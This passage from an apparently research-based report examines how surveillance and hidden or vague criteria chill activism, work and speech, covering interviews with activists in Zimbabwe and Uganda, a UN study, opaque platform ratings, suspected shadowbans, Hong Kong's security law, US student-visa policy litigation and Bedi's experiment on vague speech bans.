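Activists in other countries describe a similar withdrawal. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, journalists and human rights defenders, who had all experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Most interviewees in both countries reported similar effects.

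Surveillance led outsiders to keep their distance from activists for fear of guilt by association. A Ugandan activist said that even embassies dealt with activists as little as possible, because they thought contact would put them at risk. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023), which examines the Zimbabwean interviews more closely, describes an activist whose organisation lost business partners after the state targeted it. After the activist's abduction, fewer people commented on the organisation's social media pages, and several women's rights groups also distanced themselves.

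These accounts come mostly from people whom others avoided. They can see that someone has stopped calling but may be wrong about why. Murray and colleagues also heard from people who did the avoiding, which makes the explanation more credible. One Ugandan said they did not associate with "politically charged people" on social media, to avoid being placed in a particular group.

The other effect was distrust within the groups. One Zimbabwean activist discovered that her boyfriend, who had used a false name and never let her see his identity documents, was a state agent. She had told him she was not going to a demonstration, then went and saw him there. Afterwards she would leave friends in a bar without saying goodbye because she felt that someone was always watching her. Few people have an experience like hers, but many suspected informers, and Murray and colleagues found that the difficulty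 of proving the suspicion made the distrust worse. A group can expel an informer it finds, but if it finds nobody, the suspicion remains because innocent behaviour can't prove that a colleague is not an informer.

In Zimbabwe, informers also work online. Labour is cheap, so the state can pay people to join private WhatsApp groups and pass on screenshots, which encryption can't prevent. One man said his uncle was arrested for sharing a mock prayer about the former president in what he had thought was a group of friends. This differs from both the Stasi and the Xinjiang platform because the evidence is digital but a member of the group hands it over.

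### The UN study of 2026

Romero, Fussey and Murray published a much broader study, *Pushed into the Shadows*, in April 2026. It draws on testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 countries and territories, all targets of digital surveillance, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. In June, Romero presented a report based on the study to the Human Rights Council.

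Activists in nearly every region told Romero that they now assume they are under surveillance, though few could tell exactly who was watching them or what data the watchers had (*The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, 2026). The study found that people changed their behaviour whether the surveillance was real or only suspected. Hiding a programme will therefore not prevent a chilling effect among people who already expect to be watched.

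When activists learn that their phones have spyware, colleagues stop texting them for fear that it will capture their messages too. Donors, relatives and partners may also keep away. Romero calls this "de-socialization". The fear is reasonable, since spyware on one phone exposes everyone who writes to it. It would be much less reasonable if the activist had merely been seen at a protest.

Organisations shrink in less obvious ways. Romero (2026), in *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide*, describes movements that split their projects into separate parts so that trouble with one does not spread. Some pay salaries in cryptocurrency, or send staff on long journeys to avoid discussing sensitive matters by phone. These measures take money from their main work and cost small and rural groups the most. Others have deleted their websites and archives to protect their staff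 and contacts. Groups that become less visible may then lose donors. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* notes that some groups now describe human rights work as neutral "aid".

The study concludes that surveillance has serious chilling effects under democratic and authoritarian governments alike. Murray and colleagues cite some supporting research from Britain on protests against fracking, a method of extracting gas. Landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew permission after the police contacted them. The study covered only 152 people in 84 countries, fewer than two per country on average. That is enough to show that the same kinds of harm occur in very different places, but not to compare how common they are in each country.

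### How much the interviews can show

A claim that surveillance changed someone's behaviour is hard to disprove. Murray and colleagues quote Solove's warning that accepting such claims at face value would let anyone establish a chilling effect. They answer that many people independently described the same effects, which is harder to dismiss than one person's word.

This answer is only partly convincing. The researchers chose people because they had experienced surveillance or suspected it, and asked them for examples of how they had changed. They would probably have heard fewer such examples from activists who had been watched and carried on as before. Many interviewees also campaign against the governments that watch them, so they have reason to emphasise the harm. The studies are also not fully independent, because the Zimbabwean interviews appear in both 2023 papers and Fussey and Murray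 worked on all three studies.

The way participants are selected can also hide harm. Several people whom Stevens and colleagues approached in Zimbabwe declined or did not reply, perhaps because surveillance had made them wary of strangers. The researchers found participants through networks of human rights defenders, so an activist whom everyone had abandoned would have been hard to reach. They probably also missed people who had given up activism.

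Researchers could check some of what the interviewees describe against records. An organisation's accounts would show whether partners ended contracts after an arrest, and its pages would show whether people commented less. Phone records would show whether people stopped calling someone after the police publicly named that person, though using these records to study surveillance would itself be intrusive.

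Even if records confirmed the drop, it would be unclear how much surveillance contributed. The authorities in Zimbabwe have abducted and tortured activists. A business that drops an activist after an abduction may be afraid of the abductors, and would be even if the state kept no files. The experiments on speech, which varied only the reminder of surveillance, found much smaller effects, but their participants faced much less danger.

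### Smaller circles

Some people under surveillance find ways to keep their contacts. One well-known Zimbabwean activist said that about a third of their tweets came from people in government, business and civil society who were afraid to speak openly. Stevens and colleagues call this "brokering". The activist attracts the attention of the authorities, while the others can still take part in the conversation. Brokering only works if the senders trust the activist not to reveal their names, so surveillance gives them a reason to maintain that relationship.

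The same activist said that three or four colleagues had admitted being offered money to inform on the activist. Their admissions showed loyalty, but knowing that the state was trying to recruit informers led the activist to conclude that nobody at work was safe to trust. The activist no longer left a cup of coffee in the office kitchen, for fear of poison.

Many activists respond by working only with people they trust. A Zimbabwean activist described a "chain of trust" that must exist before anyone starts to organise, and another said their group had stopped planning large demonstrations and instead held small ones among friends. Others meet in person because they think phones are unsafe. This fits the earlier example, in which people drop acquaintances first and keep close friends even at much higher risk.

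Small circles can protect friendships and make a group harder to infiltrate, but they also make it harder to join. Political movements depend on the acquaintances and strangers whom members stop inviting. A survey limited to close friendships might show no damage from surveillance, or even stronger ties, when the movement had lost most of the people it needed for a large protest.

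## How do people respond to a score they cannot decipher?

People who know that a system scores them, but not how, tend to either experiment with ways to raise the score or do less of whatever might lower it. Many also form theories about the hidden rules but can rarely check whether those theories are right. Most of the evidence concerns freelancers, drivers and social media users, who risk losing income or an audience rather than their freedom.

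### A platform that hid its formula

The most detailed study, *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021), examines a website where companies hire freelancers for skilled work. Rahman studied the site for more than three years through interviews, archives and his own observations as a registered user. He later wrote a book about the platform, which he calls "TalentFinder". The book draws on 118 interviews, according to a review, *Inside the Invisible Cage* (Katalinić, 2025).

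When Rahman joined, freelancers could work out their own ratings and tell roughly how much a bad review would lower them. Clients scored each finished project, and larger projects counted for more, according to Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*. If the weights were proportional to price, for example, a freelancer with five stars for a $900 project and three stars for a $100 project would have a rating of 4.8.

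The rating was less useful to the platform. Rahman writes on the Marxist Sociology Blog that freelancers gamed it and nearly all of them had close to five stars, so clients could not use it to choose between them. In a 2024 Thinkers50 interview, *Decoding AI's Grip on the Workforce*, he traces the problem to eBay's five-star system for sellers, which many labour platforms copied. Workers and outsiders manipulated the open ratings, so the platforms hid how they calculated them. Rahman thinks hiding the calculation made sense at first but went too far.

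TalentFinder replaced its rating with a score from an unexplained algorithm, and fewer freelancers received the highest scores. When a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and some fell although nothing seemed to have gone wrong. Even the most successful freelancers could not work out why. One of them compared the score to a grade "based on criteria you didn't know about". Freelancers could not appeal or ask for more information.

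Workers on platforms that score them usually know some of the features behind the score but not the rules for combining them. Bellesia (2022), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, notes that the scores summarise past performance and clients' reviews, but workers cannot see the full calculation. The effects of a score can also be hard to see. TalentFinder's algorithms controlled how visible freelancers and clients were to each other, according to an extract from Rahman's book in Fast Company Middle East's *Algorithms control workers. Here is one example how*, although its terms of service said that it "merely" provided a site where they could find each other. A freelancer who received fewer offers could not easily tell whether the score was the reason.

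### Who experimented and who held back

Some freelancers tried different ways of improving their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Rahman found that three things predicted the choice: how successful they were, how much they depended on the platform for work, and whether their score had fallen.

The clearest contrast is among highly rated freelancers who earned much of their income on the platform. Those whose score had recently fallen tended to experiment to raise it again, while the others tended to cut back to protect theirs. Like the speaker in the earlier example who would lose 8 and retreats to 0.3, the second group had a lot to lose, and any new client might lower their score for a reason they could not foresee.

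The first group had just as much at stake, yet they experimented more. They may have seen from the fall in their scores that their usual way of working no longer protected them, or they may have been trying to recover a loss, which people often take more risks to do than to make a gain. A freelancer can also learn from each new score, whereas the speaker in the example chooses only once. Experimenting is therefore more attractive in real life than the example suggests, as long as one bad result does not end a career. A foreign student who could lose a visa does not have the same freedom to experiment.

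Rahman's categories are less neat than this contrast suggests. Some freelancers persuaded clients to deal with them outside the platform, which could lead the platform to suspend their accounts. Gaskell counts this as holding back, but Rahman's summary attributes it to freelancers who depended on the platform and had lost points, a group that elsewhere appears as experimenters. It is perhaps both holding back and experimenting, since these freelancers avoided being scored by risking suspension instead. Freelancers who did not depend on the platform looked for work elsewhere, but found no other platform with the same access to clients.

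Both responses hurt the platform. It earned nothing from work that clients and freelancers arranged privately, and it could lose the users who attracted clients. Freelancers whose scores had not changed were also anxious, which an operator might not have noticed if it looked only at how much they worked.

### Superstitious reactivity

*Reactivity* is changing one's behaviour because someone is evaluating it. In his doctoral thesis, *Invisible cages*, Rahman (2019) describes freelancers' behaviour on the platform he studied as *superstitious reactivity*, because they could never verify whether or how their actions affected their success.

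A freelancer's trick might work, unlike the habits of Skinner's pigeons, which made no difference to their food. But the freelancer cannot find out whether it does. Some freelancers thought they had worked out the algorithm, then found that it had changed or that it seemed to treat other people differently.

Sharing tips doesn't necessarily help freelancers work out what affects their scores. Suppose that after each project a score is equally likely to rise, fall or stay the same, whatever the freelancer does. If 90 freelancers each try a trick, such as closing every contract on a Friday, for two projects, on average 10 of them will see their scores rise both times (90 × 1/3 × 1/3). Those 10 may recommend the trick on a forum, while the other 80 probably say nothing. Forum readers then see ten success stories, much as they would if the trick worked.

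Researchers face the same problem. They can call a precaution superstitious in the strict sense only if they know the real criteria, and on this platform only the company knew them. Rahman's study is good evidence that people adjusted without knowing what worked, but it cannot show how many of their adjustments were pointless.

### Suspected shadowbans

Social media users often see no score and have to guess from the size of their audience whether a platform is penalising them. *Shadowbanning* means hiding a user's posts, or showing them to fewer people, without telling the user. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) explains that platforms do this when they expect people to evade an open sanction, for instance by opening a new account after a ban.

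Users build *folk theories*, explanations of how a system works pieced together from experience and rumour. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative American survey in which people who thought they had been shadowbanned explained why. The most common sign was a drop in likes and other engagement, which 44% mentioned, and 42% had checked from a second account whether their posts were visible. Some TikTok creators believe that the platform buries posts about marginalised groups or unpopular politics, and they change what they post to test the theory and to avoid the penalty.

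Some people try to avoid a suspected penalty by writing in code, such as "unalive" instead of "kill". This is often called *algospeak*. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested how well it works, using seven language models and 700 examples based on Covid misinformation, with five levels of disguise. As terms became more heavily disguised, the models detected them less often but also understood them less well. Human readers may understand them better than the models did, since they know the slang of their own group. Even so, disguising a word that the platform was never looking for makes a post harder to read without helping the user avoid a penalty.

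People who drop a subject altogether give up more. If the subject is lawful, their silence is a chilling effect, whether or not the platform actually penalises the subject.

### Were the users right?

Users were right that hidden demotion exists. Twitter, now X, denied shadowbanning for years and blamed apparent cases on a bug. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan tested that explanation on 2.5 million profiles. A random bug should affect users across the network more or less evenly, but the affected accounts tended to be connected to one another, so a bug was unlikely to be the cause. The company began to acknowledge the practice in its terms of service in 2024. But Ibrahim and Girmay also cite a study that repeatedly checked about 25,000 American accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like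 bots.

Theories about what triggers a penalty have been less accurate. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 40 million posts on X about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 American election, comparing how many people saw each post after adjusting for its author's popularity. The typical post with a link to another website had about an eighth of the visibility of a post without one in the Ukraine data, and about a quarter in the election data. This was true regardless of the post's politics or the linked site's reliability. The researchers found no systematic penalty for particular viewpoints or communities.

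Galeazzi and colleagues found large differences in visibility between individual accounts on X. The *Kyiv Independent*, a Ukrainian newspaper, had about 12 times the typical visibility of RT, a Russian state outlet of similar popularity, and Donald Trump had about four times that of Kamala Harris. Someone who noticed only these pairs could easily conclude that X was favouring one side. The researchers could see view counts but not the algorithm, so they inferred that X penalises links.

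If the link penalty is real, users can stop voicing an opinion because they misunderstand why few people see their posts. Suppose a campaigner posts links to articles that criticise a government, and hardly anyone sees the posts. The campaigner concludes that X is suppressing criticism and stops criticising the government, when leaving out the links would have brought the readers back. If X had told users about the penalty, the campaigner would have known to leave out the links and keep criticising the government.

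Ibrahim and Girmay followed 67 TikTok accounts that were for or against Trump, Israel or American immigration enforcement, and recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour in April 2026. When they treated each hourly reading as separate evidence, the gap in reach between the two sides appeared overwhelming. The odds of such a result arising by chance were less than one in 10<sup>140</sup>.

That result came from counting the same information many times. A video with 10,000 views at noon will have nearly as many at one o'clock, so a hundred hourly readings hold little more information than one. The 173,050 readings on the three topics held only about as much information as 960 independent videos, from a few dozen accounts. To test the method, Ibrahim and Girmay assigned accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist. The method still reported a significant difference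 95% of the time.

When they compared whole accounts instead, the gap disappeared. A randomly chosen pro-Trump account had greater reach relative to its followers than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account about 54% of the time, which is close to chance. But with so few accounts, the true figure could be as high as about 75%, so the study rules out a very strong bias but not a milder one. There were too few immigration accounts to support any conclusion.

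Ibrahim and Girmay did not test whether TikTok demotes individual posts or buries posts about marginalised groups. Creators may be right that it does both, but their usual evidence, a shrinking audience, is weak because an audience can shrink for many reasons. The anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts also received more likes, shares and saves per view than their opponents, and a creator with such an audience could easily wonder why a popular post had not reached more people.

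### China's social credit system

China's social credit system is a collection of blacklists, lists of praised people and companies, and local schemes, run by different agencies and cities. Many people outside China instead imagine a single secret score that the state gives every citizen. Such a score would be the largest example of the problem in this section.

Engelmann and colleagues (2019), in *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, analysed 194,829 records of behaviour on Beijing's official social credit website and 942 reports on Credit China, the national one. The authorities described the conduct they punished in detail but were much vaguer about what earned a reward, so someone reading the records could more easily learn which offences lead to a blacklist than how to win praise.

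Clear rules about punishment and vague rules about rewards should affect people differently. People who know which acts are punished have no need to stay far inside the limit. When the authorities are vague about rewards, people who want one have to guess what earns it, and may put effort into good deeds that do not count. These are predictions, because Engelmann and colleagues studied what the authorities published, not how people reacted to it. Their records also contain little information about local schemes in other cities.

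Clear sanctions can still be harsh or unfair. A blacklist can shame people in public, and the state can define conduct that seems lawful as an offence. But the common picture is wrong about which Chinese systems are secret. The Xinjiang police platform and the health codes that trapped bank protesters in Zhengzhou are much better examples of systems that judged people by criteria they could not see.

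### How much does secrecy add?

TalentFinder comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same freelancers worked under a rating they could calculate and then under one they could not. But the new algorithm also gave fewer people top scores. A freelancer who began to turn down work may have been reacting to a lower score or tougher competition, and might have done the same if the platform had published the new formula. To separate the effect of secrecy from that of strictness, a platform would have to make its rating stricter for everyone and explain the new formula to only half of its users.

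Ride-hailing drivers offer a partial comparison, because they cut back even when they know what counts. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022) describes research by Rahman and Lindsey Cameron, who spent three years as a driver and a passenger on a ride-hailing platform. Drivers there knew that low star ratings from passengers could hurt them, but not which passengers would give them. Some cancelled rides when a passenger seemed rude. Freelancers on a second platform, which Rahman studied, quizzed clients before accepting work, asked them to split one project into several contracts to collect several good ratings, or abandoned a job unpaid to avoid a bad rating.

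These workers understood the criterion and still turned down lawful, paid work, so the freelancers who cut back on TalentFinder might have done so even if its scoring had not been secret. But a driver who cancels a ride certainly avoids that passenger's rating, while a freelancer facing an unexplained score cannot tell whether taking fewer jobs protects the score or lowers it. Secrecy may therefore increase the amount of work people give up without benefit more than it increases the total amount they give up.

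The star ratings were not fully open either, since the platforms fed them into algorithms that decided how visible workers were and whether they could keep working. Workers also had less power to resist as a job went on. Once it was over, they could only dispute the rating or give the customer a bad one in return, and both were unlikely to help.

A more recent survey has more participants but provides less evidence about secrecy. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks online, in three rounds. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, felt less fairly treated and worried more about privacy. These attitudes were linked to whether they intended to comply with, alter or resist the surveillance. The loss of trust and perceived fairness was greater among workers who felt the system took information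 about them out of context.

That feeling overlaps with opacity but is not the same. A worker may know exactly how a platform calculates a score and still object that it ignores a sick child or a broken laptop. The survey also recorded what workers intended to do, not what they did. It recruited them through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, so it probably missed anyone whom surveillance had driven out of online work.

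Evidence from Reddit bears more directly on disclosure. Galeazzi and colleagues cite research showing that when moderators gave users a meaningful explanation for removing a post, the site was less likely to remove their later posts. The users may have learned the rule or become more cautious in general, and the number of removals doesn't show which. A later section describes experiments that are better suited to separating these explanations because they hide a rule from some people and show it to others.

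An explanation must also be true to be useful. The same paper cites a study that found TikTok's reasons for removing videos were often implausible or misleading. Users who believe a false reason will change the wrong thing, just as they would with a wrong theory of their own, and they have less cause to doubt the platform's explanation.

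## Do vague rules about speech silence more than clear ones?

Vague rules probably silence more lawful speech than clear ones when the penalty is severe, because people who cannot tell what is forbidden avoid subjects that nobody meant to forbid. Most of the evidence comes from stories, court testimony and Twitter data. An experiment that compared a vague ban on words with a clear one found only a slight difference, but the penalty was two dollars.

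### Control parables

Punishment, imprisonment and violence affect far fewer than 1% of Chinese journalists and lawyers, according to Stern and Hassid (2012) in *Amplifying Silence*. They argue that *control parables*, cautionary stories people tell each other about why somebody got into trouble, keep the other 99% in line. These stories "counsel caution and restrict political possibilities", according to a definition quoted in layilin's course notes, *Spring23-33852*.

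Control parables are largely speculation. When the authorities punish someone without giving a reason, colleagues come up with their own explanations, and an ambiguous new regulation can also prompt such stories. People use these stories to navigate the area between what the government tolerates and what it forbids. The stories can therefore encourage risks as well as caution, since someone who thinks they know why a colleague was punished may feel safe doing everything else.

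Suppose a newspaper dismisses an editor over an article that blamed a factory for a chemical spill, named a local official and appeared during a party congress, and nobody says which of these features mattered. Articles can have any combination of the three, which makes eight kinds. A published rule against naming officials would forbid four of them. A colleague who avoids all three features gives up seven. If the newsroom decides the congress was the problem, its reporters will wait until it ends and then write about spills and officials, which is safe only if they guessed right.

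Stern and Hassid's evidence is the stories themselves, which show how people explain a punishment to each other but not how much less they write as a result. The 1% figure shows that punishment is rare, but things other than vague rules could keep the rest in line. Some journalists may agree with the government, and others may have editors who remove anything risky before it is printed.

Such stories also reach some people more easily than others. Stern and Hassid found that control parables are rare online, partly because few people want to discuss a crackdown where they know the government is watching. A lawyer with many colleagues in the capital will probably hear more of these stories than one who works alone in a small town.

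### Who knows where the limits are?

The political scientists Gueorguiev, Shao and Crabtree argue that people without ties to the regime censor themselves more because they know less about the limits. Someone with an uncle in the propaganda department can ask him whether a subject is safe, but people without such a contact have to guess, and when the penalty is heavy it makes sense to guess cautiously.

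In Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan, people who followed foreign media, whom he considered better informed, were less likely than others to refuse to answer before any reminder of surveillance. Gueorguiev and colleagues would predict this if these people did know more about the limits. The reminder silenced mainly the same group, which seems to contradict their argument, but Karpa was measuring how much people changed after the reminder, and the argument is about how much people hold back in general.

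The two arguments also concern different kinds of knowledge. People who follow foreign media may know that a subject is dangerous, while people with ties to the regime may know how much they can say about it. In the earlier example, where a speaker would lose 8 for crossing a limit, a speaker who has never heard of the limit says everything (level 1). Learning only that a limit exists lowers this to 0.3, and learning exactly where it is raises it to 0.6.

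If this is right, an operator who announces that a system monitors "political content" would move people from the first group to the second and silence them, while one who announces exactly which posts count would move them to the third. Nobody has tested this with Karpa's respondents.

### Hong Kong's security law

Hong Kong's national security law took effect on 30 June 2020. It punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with sentences of up to life in prison. It defines these offences so broadly that residents could not easily tell which opinions were still safe to express.

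Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, compared Twitter discussion in Hong Kong with that of a control group. Lantern, which develops software for getting round internet censorship, summarises the Covid findings. Discussion of Covid in Hong Kong kept falling after mid-2020 and did not pick up during the city's very large outbreak in March 2022. In the control group, people talked more about Covid when infections rose near them.

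Covid is a useful test of whether people over-comply, because the security law may not cover it at all. Mainland China had censored discussion of the virus, though. Wang and colleagues interpret the silence as a general chilling effect that reached even subjects whose political status was unclear. People in Hong Kong may have used the mainland's limits as a guide to their own, much as Chinese journalists use the story of a dismissed colleague.

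The control group makes it unlikely that people in Hong Kong had just become bored with the virus, since people elsewhere became interested again whenever infections rose. It cannot rule out changes particular to Hong Kong. Many residents emigrated after the law took effect, and those who talked most about politics may have been the most likely to leave the city or the platform. Some would have left because of the law, but those who moved abroad and tweeted about the outbreak there were not silenced.

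Mak and colleagues surveyed the same people in Hong Kong more than once and found no direct effect on expression. The two results can both be true, because people who move from public posts to closed groups of friends may express as many opinions as before while tweeting less. Surveys also rely on people telling a stranger how freely they speak, and the law gave them a reason to be careful about that too. Neither study compares the law with a clearer one, so they cannot show how much of any silence came from its vagueness and how much from the threat of life imprisonment.

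### Opinions that could cost a visa

In 2025 the US government told foreign students that they could lose their visas for some political activity, but described that activity in several different ways. The statements in the table come from Judge Young's 2025 opinion in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

| Date in 2025 | Stated reason for excluding or removing someone | What it leaves unclear |
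|---|---|---|
| 20 January, executive order | Bearing "hostile attitudes" towards American citizens, culture, government or institutions | Which opinions count as hostile |
| 6 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Supporting a designated terrorist organisation | Whether attending a protest or criticising Israel counts as support |
| 27 March, Rubio | Taking part in movements that vandalise universities or take over buildings | Whether someone who only shares the movement's opinions has taken part |
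| 28 March, Rubio | Anything that would have led the government to refuse the visa in the first place | Why the government refuses visas |

The last of these is the broadest. Rubio later acknowledged that some rejected applicants "can't tell you why their visa was denied". Anyone trying to follow his standard would therefore have to know the reasons for refusals that the government doesn't explain.

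Officials had no precise rule either. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued the government, and the trial took place in Boston in July 2025. Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office that investigated protesters, testified that his staff looked for support for terrorist organisations. Nobody had given them a definition of support. He said it could be anything from statements in support of a terrorist leader to donations of money, and that he did not want to go into more detail. When Young asked a State Department adviser whether someone could lose a visa for nonviolent protest alone, she replied that it was "a difficult question to answer".

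Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Analysts reviewed about 5,000 people and wrote reports on fewer than 5% of them. Students could have checked whether the website listed them, but the government's use of it was confirmed only at a trial. Because human analysts did this work, the case is better evidence about unclear criteria than about automated scoring.

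A clearer account of the rules might have done little to help Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University near Boston. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper asking the university to sell its investments in companies tied to Israel. A State Department memo recorded that investigators had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public statements supporting terrorism, but still recommended revoking her visa on the "totality of the circumstances". John Armstrong, who approved the revocation, testified that he had relied on her actions and associations rather than her words. Young found evidence only of the article, her criticism of Israel, and her membership of a group that had criticised the university alongside a group that is now banned.

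An official who weighs everything together has no rule to publish. Even if the government had released the memo to every student, they would not have known which part of Öztürk's conduct to avoid.

### What noncitizen academics stopped doing

On 25 March 2025, plain-clothes agents arrested Öztürk on the street, and a security camera filmed the arrest. The video made her case something like a control parable. Rubio said on 27 March that the government might have revoked more than 300 visas, and on 28 March that the overwhelming majority of students would keep theirs. As with Chinese journalists, punishing a few people could influence many others.

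Witnesses responded to the arrest in different ways. Professor Hyska, an AAUP member, decided it was not safe to publish an article she had written criticising the Trump administration, though she had published similar criticism before. Professor Nickel stopped going to protests, writing publicly and signing open letters. He also cancelled a trip abroad to see his terminally ill brother. Veena Dubal, the AAUP's general counsel, said noncitizens who used to be very active in its meetings now stayed away or kept their cameras off.

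Armstrong said in court that criticism of Israel or of US foreign policy could make someone deportable, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Official Confirms State Department Considered Statements Critical of Israel and US*. So Hyska may have guessed correctly that her article was risky, depending on what it said, even though it was about the administration and Öztürk's was about Israel. Nickel's precautions went much further, and he probably gave up many things that would have brought no trouble.

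The witnesses wanted the plaintiffs to win, which weakens their testimony. But Young had refused to allow anonymous testimony, so the most frightened people probably did not appear. Hyska's draft was also among the exhibits, so the court could read what she had decided not to say.

The testimony does not separate the effect of vagueness from that of fear of arrest. A clear rule that noncitizens must not criticise Israel would also have silenced people on that subject, perhaps more completely than the vague policy did. It might have left Hyska free to publish an article on something else and Nickel free to visit his brother. A clear rule would have reduced the number of subjects people avoided, but it would still have been a serious and unacceptable restriction on speech.

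### The rulings so far

On 30 September 2025, Young ruled that officials had set out to chill the speech of the associations' noncitizen members. He found this by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than civil cases usually require, and held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens.

The plaintiffs also argued that the policy was unconstitutionally vague. The court dismissed that claim because the clarity requirement does not apply to unwritten policies, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025). On this reasoning, an agency can lose a vagueness case over a badly drafted published rule but not over an unwritten one. People subject to an unwritten policy know even less about its limits, but they can challenge it only on other legal grounds, as the professors successfully did.

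On 22 January 2026, Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the plaintiffs. Young also gave the associations' members a quick way to challenge adverse changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court has suspended that part of the order. The government filed its latest brief, the *Government's Response and Reply* (2026), on 29 October, and by late November oral argument had not been scheduled.

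A second court reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio*, Judge Noël Wise agreed with Stanford University's student newspaper that the legal provisions the government used to cancel visas and deport students for their opinions were unconstitutional. The newspaper had said some international students were afraid to speak out, according to CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules*.

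These victories may not bring the speech back quickly. *AAUP v. Rubio and Big Chill* (2025), a commentary on the law blog Balkinization, welcomes Young's ruling but notes that a chill is difficult for courts to repair. Even after a judge forbids a policy, people who learned the limits from a video of an arrest may not trust a ruling that is under appeal.

The government has also extended its monitoring of what visa holders say. On the day of Öztürk's arrest, Rubio ordered consular officers to screen the social media of visa applicants and people who already had visas. The Knight Institute has sued for records of why the White House office that reviews regulations approved a policy of mandatory social media disclosure after rejecting a nearly identical one. According to a complaint summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*,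 Rubio announced in December 2025 that the government would exclude or deport five people under a policy aimed at noncitizens who support stricter moderation of online platforms. The researchers who brought that lawsuit also claim a chilling effect, saying that their noncitizen members fear detention for a kind of work that had little to do with the earlier cases.

### Bedi's "myth"

The legal scholar Suneal Bedi doubts that chilling effects matter as much as courts assume. American judges have worried about them since 1952, when the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made state employees swear they had not belonged to "subversive" organisations. In *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* (2021), Bedi argues that this concern rests on very little evidence, much of it from surveys such as Penney's that ask people what they would do.

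Bedi tested the idea by asking 318 Americans to write an extremely negative review of a bad meal. He recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. One group had no restrictions. A second could not use ten listed words, such as "putrid", "vomit" and some swear words. A third received a vague ban on foul, racially charged or offensive language. Anyone who broke their group's rule would lose their $2 payment.

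He chose bans that should not have affected anyone. In a trial run without restrictions, nobody had used the ten words or written anything in the three categories. If the reviews changed anyway, people must have been avoiding things the rule allowed.

A computer program then scored the wording. The two emotion scores in the table are percentages of the words in a review. Overall tone combines them on a separate scale, where higher means more positive.

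| | No ban | Ten banned words | Vague ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 100 | 106 | 112 |
| Overall tone | 23.9 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| Positive emotion | 1.74 | 1.83 | 2.47 |
| Negative emotion | 2.52 | 2.35 | 2.44 |

People under the vague ban used more positive words than the other two groups, though the difference was less than one word in a hundred, and just as many negative words. Bedi then showed thirty of the reviews to 146 other people, who were equally unwilling to eat at the restaurants whichever group the reviewer had been in. He concludes that the restrictions slightly changed the tone of the reviews but not their message. He also suggests that this can be good, because more civil language may keep people in a conversation that insults would drive them out of.

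Bedi reports that even the clear ban, a list of ten words, made the tone significantly more positive, with a probability of 0.032 that chance alone would produce such a gap. The averages and spreads he gives imply a probability of about 0.3, so the printed figure is probably a slip for 0.32. If so, only the vague ban had a detectable effect on tone, which fits the theory he is criticising better than his title suggests. The evidence that the vague ban had more effect is still mixed, because the two bans differed significantly in their effect on positive words but not on overall tone.

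His conclusion about the message is weaker. He told everyone to write an extremely negative review, so they had little room to soften it. They could not safely stay silent either, because anyone who left the study lost the same $2 as someone who broke the rule. Bedi notes that the bans did not drive people out, but outside an experiment people usually lose nothing by staying silent and take a risk only if they speak. The readers also saw only ten reviews from each group, too few to detect a modest difference even with 429 ratings per group.

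The small penalty matters most, because in the worked example people retreat from a hidden limit only if they have a lot to lose. Participants risked only $2, not their jobs, homes or visas, and nobody should be expected to abandon an opinion for that amount. Bedi accepts that people may react differently to a government, to a heavier penalty or when writing about politics, and he predicts that harsher sanctions would chill speech more.

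Karpa's experiment and the Swiss one address part of his complaint about surveys, because participants actually withheld answers. Neither compared a vague rule with a clear one, though Bedi's experiment did, on a subject that hardly anyone is afraid to discuss.

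## What do experiments find when the rule or the odds are hidden?

Hiding the odds of getting caught makes some people more careful and others less careful. When researchers make the rule vague, people usually break it more often, but the penalties in those experiments are small, imaginary or absent. Researchers can't threaten volunteers with punishments like deportation, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to secret criteria when the punishment is severe.

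Most experiments hide the odds of being watched, but participants know what counts as a violation. An experiment with phone users in Kenya comes closest to testing a secret score, because the researchers hid the criteria from some people and showed them to others.

### Hidden patrols on two roads

Calford and DeAngelo, in *Ambiguity and enforcement*, had 182 students at Purdue University play a game between an officer and a driver. The instructions called them "supervisor" and "worker" so that feelings about the police or speeding would not affect the result. The officer set a level of monitoring, from 0 to 0.9, on each of two roads. The driver then chose to speed on one of the roads or not at all.

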